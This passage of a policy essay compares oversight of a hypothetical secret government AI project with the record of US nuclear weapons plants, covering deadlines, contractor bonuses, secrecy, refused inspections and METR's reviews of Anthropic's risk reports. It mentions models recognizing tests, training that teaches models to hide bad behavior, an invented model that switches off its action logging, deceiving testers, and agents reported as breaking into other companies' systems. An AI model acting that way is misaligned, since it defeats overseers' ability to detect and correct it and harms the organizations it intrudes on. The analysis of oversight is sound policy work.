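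Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argues the opposite in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that by default only a few dozen people would check whether a secret system was safe, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one could leak. He predicts the group would probably end up trusting a system that lacked the goals its builders intended. Even if the system did what they wanted, the group would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

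Both sides can cite the Manhattan Project. It showed that the government could build a huge secret program quickly, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, and Kokotajlo points out that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. Secrecy that hides a program from domestic critics but not from foreign spies has most of the drawbacks of secrecy and few of the benefits. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on much better security than the wartime project had.

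Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with today's lightly regulated companies. They rate the risk from terrorists and other malicious users as low under a national project and high under the companies, because a single project could restrict access. But they rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, and they consider war a greater risk under a national project. These ratings are their own judgments, and they favor an international halt over either approach. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI, but proposes seven safety features in case it does, including a board with legal power to block the training of a new model.

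Other writers doubt that nuclear history is a good guide. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts the comparison where it highlights the danger of letting one person make enormous decisions. But she says that, unlike launching a nuclear weapon, releasing an AI model does harm indirectly, when people later misuse it. The historian Adam Tooze objects more broadly in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people choose historical analogies with reassuring endings, such as an arms race that governments managed to control.

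Gibbons's objection weakens a comparison with the weapons plants less than one with the weapons themselves. The plants are relevant because of how officials supervised contractors, met deadlines and kept secrets, all of which officials in an AI project would also do. Tooze's warning does apply to the comparison with the plants. The contamination at Hanford stayed where later governments could find it and pay to clean it up, but an AI accident might not leave anyone able to do that.

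### Deadlines and capability milestones

At Rocky Flats, which made bomb cores, DOE gave Rockwell high environmental ratings and large bonuses while waste was piling up outdoors. The equivalent product in an AI project would be a capable model, such as one that reaches a certain level of skill at hacking or scientific research by a certain date. The officials who set the date would also decide whether a safety test could delay it.

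A state AI project would probably face similar pressure. Fear that China will build advanced AI first is a central argument for having such a project, so its leaders would probably treat any delay as a danger in itself. Yet AI developers also have a reason for caution that Hanford's managers lacked. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten its builders along with everyone else, much as a naval reactor threatens its own crew. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026, even though they were in a commercial race. But such restraint depends on leaders believing the danger is real, and a deadline gives them a reason to doubt it.

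The weapons record suggests that a self-regulating AI project will usually postpone or waive a required safety review when it conflicts with a capability milestone. An auditor with a security clearance could test this by listing every such conflict in the project's first two years and counting how often the review was postponed or waived.

### Who runs the tests

DOE learned most of what it knew about Rocky Flats from Rockwell. Officials in charge of a state AI project would likewise depend on its laboratories for information, because few people outside the leading companies know how to test the newest models or interpret the results.

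A recent example comes from Anthropic, which uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this protection that lasted about eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but the public learned of it from the company's own report, and a less candid developer could have fixed the problem and said nothing.

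An AI inspector would have a large advantage over GAO's auditors at Hanford, who could not copy a leaking tank. A model is a file, so an outside team can run its own tests on an exact copy. The advantage shrinks if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on safety benchmarks. In that case, three independent teams could test the same model and all see the same misleadingly good behavior, even if none of them relied on the laboratory's figures.

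If dependence on the contractor's data matters as much in a state AI project as it did at Rocky Flats, an outside team with full access should, in its first year, find at least one serious problem that the laboratory had left out of its reports to the government. A year of thorough testing that found nothing new would be evidence against the comparison, though weaker if the models recognized the tests.

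### Secrecy and embarrassment

Hanford's officials kept some figures secret because they could reveal plutonium output, and others because they might alarm the public. The leaders of a state AI project would have both motives. A rival could learn from a hacking test score how far the project had come. A report that the model had deceived its testers would also be embarrassing. Kokotajlo expects project leaders to fear a public backlash and attempts to shut the project down, as well as foreign competition.

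Officials would have somewhat weaker legal grounds for secrecy than the AEC had. Information about atomic weapons is classified from its creation, but Congress has not applied that rule to AI research, so someone has to decide that the research meets the ordinary test for classification. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information also forbids officials from classifying anything to prevent embarrassment. These limits may not do much to prevent secrecy, because similar ones existed in the 1950s and Hanford's managers avoided them by keeping unclassified information from the press.

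After the first serious incident that outsiders detect, the project's first public statement will probably make it sound less serious than internal reports from the same week. Historians might have to wait decades to compare the two. Congress could run a quicker test by giving a cleared reviewer a random sample of the project's withheld incident reports and asking how many contain anything a rival could use. GAO's auditors saw no pattern of hiding bad news when they read secret files at Naval Reactors, so the reviewer might well find most of the secrecy justified.

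### Refused inspections

DOE cited national security to keep environmental inspectors out of Rocky Flats, which was a weak excuse. A state AI project could make the same argument more credibly, because inspectors would need to test the model itself, which is also what foreign spies would most want to steal. Officials could refuse an inspection in good faith and still leave a serious hazard undiscovered.

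One way to reduce this conflict is to let an inspector question the model on the project's own computers, without ever holding the weights. In early 2026 four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their risks in a pilot assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, that the companies used internally. The pilot shows that such inspections are practical, but because the companies took part by choice, it does not show that a reluctant government would permit them.

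The Safety Board's recent experience suggests that officials resisting oversight of a state AI project would more often leave requests without a final answer than refuse them outright, because they would have to justify a refusal but not a delay. Requests about the newest models would probably wait longest. A public count of requests, refusals and unanswered requests would be enough to check this without revealing what anyone asked to see.

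### Warnings without force

Reviewers told the AEC for years that Hanford's tanks were only a stopgap, and the AEC generally agreed but did not solve the problem. Outside evaluators of AI companies have a similar weakness. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

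Gyges is right about authority, but a reviewer without power can still have influence by publishing. At Hanford, news of the leak from tank T-106 achieved much more than the secret audits had. METR can also embarrass a company by publishing. Reviewers inside a classified project would have neither legal power nor an audience, so their reviews would be more like the secret audit of 1968 than METR's published reports.

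Overseers might have some influence through the project's staff. A project that needs a few hundred unusually skilled people cannot easily ignore a warning that those people believe. But the nuclear record predicts that the project will accept most recommendations, quickly carry out those that take little time, and miss its own deadlines on those that require a pause. To test this fairly, an overseer would have to sort the recommendations by how much they were likely to delay the project, and do so before the project replied.

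### What METR learned from withheld material

Anthropic published a redacted version of its risk report on August 14, 2026, and let METR read the internal version. The two versions offer a rare chance to see how much an outside reader learns from material withheld from the public.

The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the company's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that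 Anthropic had left out of the public version, they concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication or removed passages, but did neither. In October the company gave six METR researchers much wider access, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it cannot publish all of its safety evidence, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer veto publication. It can still remove certain kinds of information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals are justified.

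METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

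In both reviews, the withheld material changed METR's reasons and confidence more than its verdict. A member of the public who trusted the published summary would have been roughly right about the level of risk in July, but would have had a poor idea of how close the company was to a warning level or what would happen once the models became more capable. With a state project, Congress would most need those facts in advance.

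METR's access did not make the evidence public. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. This may be a sound reason, much like the reason for withholding figures that revealed plutonium output, but outside readers cannot judge it. They do know that important evidence is missing, because METR had the right to tell them. Anthropic invited its reviewers, so a state project that accepted outsiders reluctantly would probably let them see less.

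### A dangerous finding on its way up

An invented case shows how the mechanisms work together. Suppose a laboratory in a state AI project can earn a bonus of up to $400 million a year, 75 percent of it for reaching capability milestones and 25 percent for safety, which is about the weight safety had in Rockwell's ratings. In May an engineer finds that a new model sometimes switches off the software that records its actions. The milestone is due on June 30, and a proper investigation would take three months.

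If the laboratory reports the problem and pauses, it loses the $300 million for the milestone but keeps the $100 million for safety. If it hides the problem, it gets the full $400 million unless someone finds out, in which case it gets nothing. A laboratory that cared only about the bonus would hide the problem unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 75 percent. DOE's later rule gave environment, safety and health at least 51 percent of the score. With a 51 percent weighting, reporting would earn more than hiding if the chance of discovery was above 49 percent. A fixed fee, such as Naval Reactors paid its main contractors, would remove the reward for hiding the problem.

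Most managers care about more than a bonus, and many would report the problem anyway. The table shows what would happen to that report as it moved up the hierarchy, assuming the project had copied the practices at Rocky Flats.

| Who has the report | What could stop it | Practice at Rocky Flats |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's supervisor | The supervisor asks for a quick fix that lets the model pass its test | A foreman allegedly told a worker to cap soft waste blocks with concrete |
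| The laboratory's managers | They tell the government about a minor recording fault, now corrected | Rockwell drafted letters that DOE sent under its own name |
| The government's project office | It has nobody free to read the original records | At most the equivalent of two full-time employees oversaw environmental work |
| Headquarters | It pays the bonus without reading the laboratory's evaluation of itself | Headquarters did not review Rockwell's ratings |
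| Outside inspectors | They hear a rumor and ask for the records, and the project refuses | DOE turned away nearly all inspectors before the FBI raid |

The report would be most likely to disappear in the first two steps, before anyone had to classify it. Declassification would then reveal little, since the only document in the government's files would describe a minor fault. The quick fix is also more dangerous than it was with the waste blocks, because training a model until it passes a test may teach it to hide the bad behavior during tests instead of removing that behavior.

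Even fairly honest organizations lose information when reports pass through many levels. If each of the five levels passed on an accurate account four times out of five, it would get through all five only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Suppose the engineer could also write directly to an outside board, and that this worked half the time, independently of the main chain. The chance that the warning reached someone with the power to act would double to about two in three.

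Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel of this kind, in which a representative would speak for the engineer to keep them anonymous. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Any official could write a CRITIC message, but by 1979 only the National Security Agency could send it on. If an AI project copied this feature, one office could block its emergency channel.

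### Where the cases differ

Martell and Poet could expose Rocky Flats because its plutonium had blown onto land that they could visit. A model that deceives its testers inside a classified data center leaves nothing outside for a scientist to sample, unless it is an agent that gets onto the internet. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations, which could look for traces on their own computers. Outsiders might therefore detect that an agent had escaped, but they would have little chance of detecting what it did before that.

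Harm from AI could also spread much faster and further. Hanford's tanks leaked for decades, which gave auditors, reporters and eventually the state of Washington time to force improvements. A stolen or uncontrolled model could reach computers worldwide within hours. Most improvements at the nuclear weapons complex came after the damage, so its record is less reassuring than it looks. Outside checks on a state AI project would have to be working before the first serious accident.

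The hazard from AI is also harder to measure. Scientists at Hanford could count curies and estimate doses, though they disagreed about the results for decades. Cotra points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even an honest project could therefore misjudge the danger, and so could its regulator. Colorado could argue about the right limit for plutonium in soil because the hazard could be expressed as a number. Until AI has comparable measures, an outside regulator would rely more on judgment, and its advantage over a skilled operator would be smaller than at a weapons plant.

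Finally, an unhappy AI researcher can easily join a competitor or start a company, whereas a Hanford engineer who objected to the plant's practices had few other plutonium plants to move to. The threat of losing staff should make managers more willing to listen, and employees who leave take their knowledge to people who can recognize a problem. But a state project could remove much of this advantage. If the government reserved the most powerful computers for a single project, no rival laboratory could do the same work, and security clearances would limit what former employees could say.

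### Arrangements the record favors, and their costs

The nuclear record most strongly supports an outside regulator that can enter the laboratories, run its own tests and stop work. Rocky Flats took state regulators more seriously when they threatened to close it, and the Justice Department's 1984 opinion brought in outside enforcement of waste law while protecting weapons secrets. For an AI project, Congress would have to put the regulator outside the agency responsible for the project's milestones and state that the regulator's powers applied to the federal government.

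Each inspector would give foreign intelligence services another person to recruit or hack. A few dozen inspectors would add little risk to a project that already employed thousands, though one spy might be enough. Inspectors could reduce the risk by working on site and leaving the model weights there. The project could also withhold most instructions for training the model faster, since a regulator would have little use for them.

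How much reviews slow the project depends on whether teams can work on the next model during them. Suppose the project trains a new model every four months and each review takes one month. If the work can overlap, each model arrives a month late, but the project still finishes three a year. Cooling Hanford's fuel for longer had the same effect. But if each model does much of the work of building the next one, the reviews cannot overlap with training, and three models take fifteen months instead of twelve. Reviewing models only before release would avoid this delay, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model could cause catastrophic harm earlier, during training or while its developers use it internally.

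Changing how the government pays its contractors would not weaken security. A fixed fee would remove the reward for hiding a problem until after a milestone. It would also give the laboratories less reason to hurry, which a government that believed it was losing a race might not accept. As a compromise, the government could pay for milestones only after an outside team had confirmed the safety results, and reward laboratories for reporting problems themselves.

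An advisory board modeled on the Safety Board would be cheaper and quicker to set up than a regulator. It would be much better than nothing if it could publish its warnings, but a President could weaken it by leaving its seats empty. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that would have to approve important steps, such as training a new model. Leaving that board empty would stop the project, so the President would have a strong reason to fill its seats. But a Senate dispute over nominations could also stop the project, perhaps at a dangerous moment.

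Kokotajlo wants much more openness than any of these arrangements would provide. He suggests that developers publish how capable their internal models are, along with a "safety case", a written argument that the models are not endangering the public. He would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers use the models under close monitoring. That many outsiders could find problems that a small team would miss, but few governments that started a secret project would agree to it. Publishing the capability scores and a shortened safety case is more realistic. Rivals would learn something about what was possible, and Kokotajlo admits that this would help some bad actors, though he thinks China would probably learn most of it anyway. He may be too confident about China, since Aschenbrenner's whole case depends on keeping China out.

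The project could still publish warnings that reveal little about its methods, as Hanford could have warned the public about fish from the Columbia River. For example, it could announce that a model had evaded monitoring and that work had paused, without explaining how to build the model.
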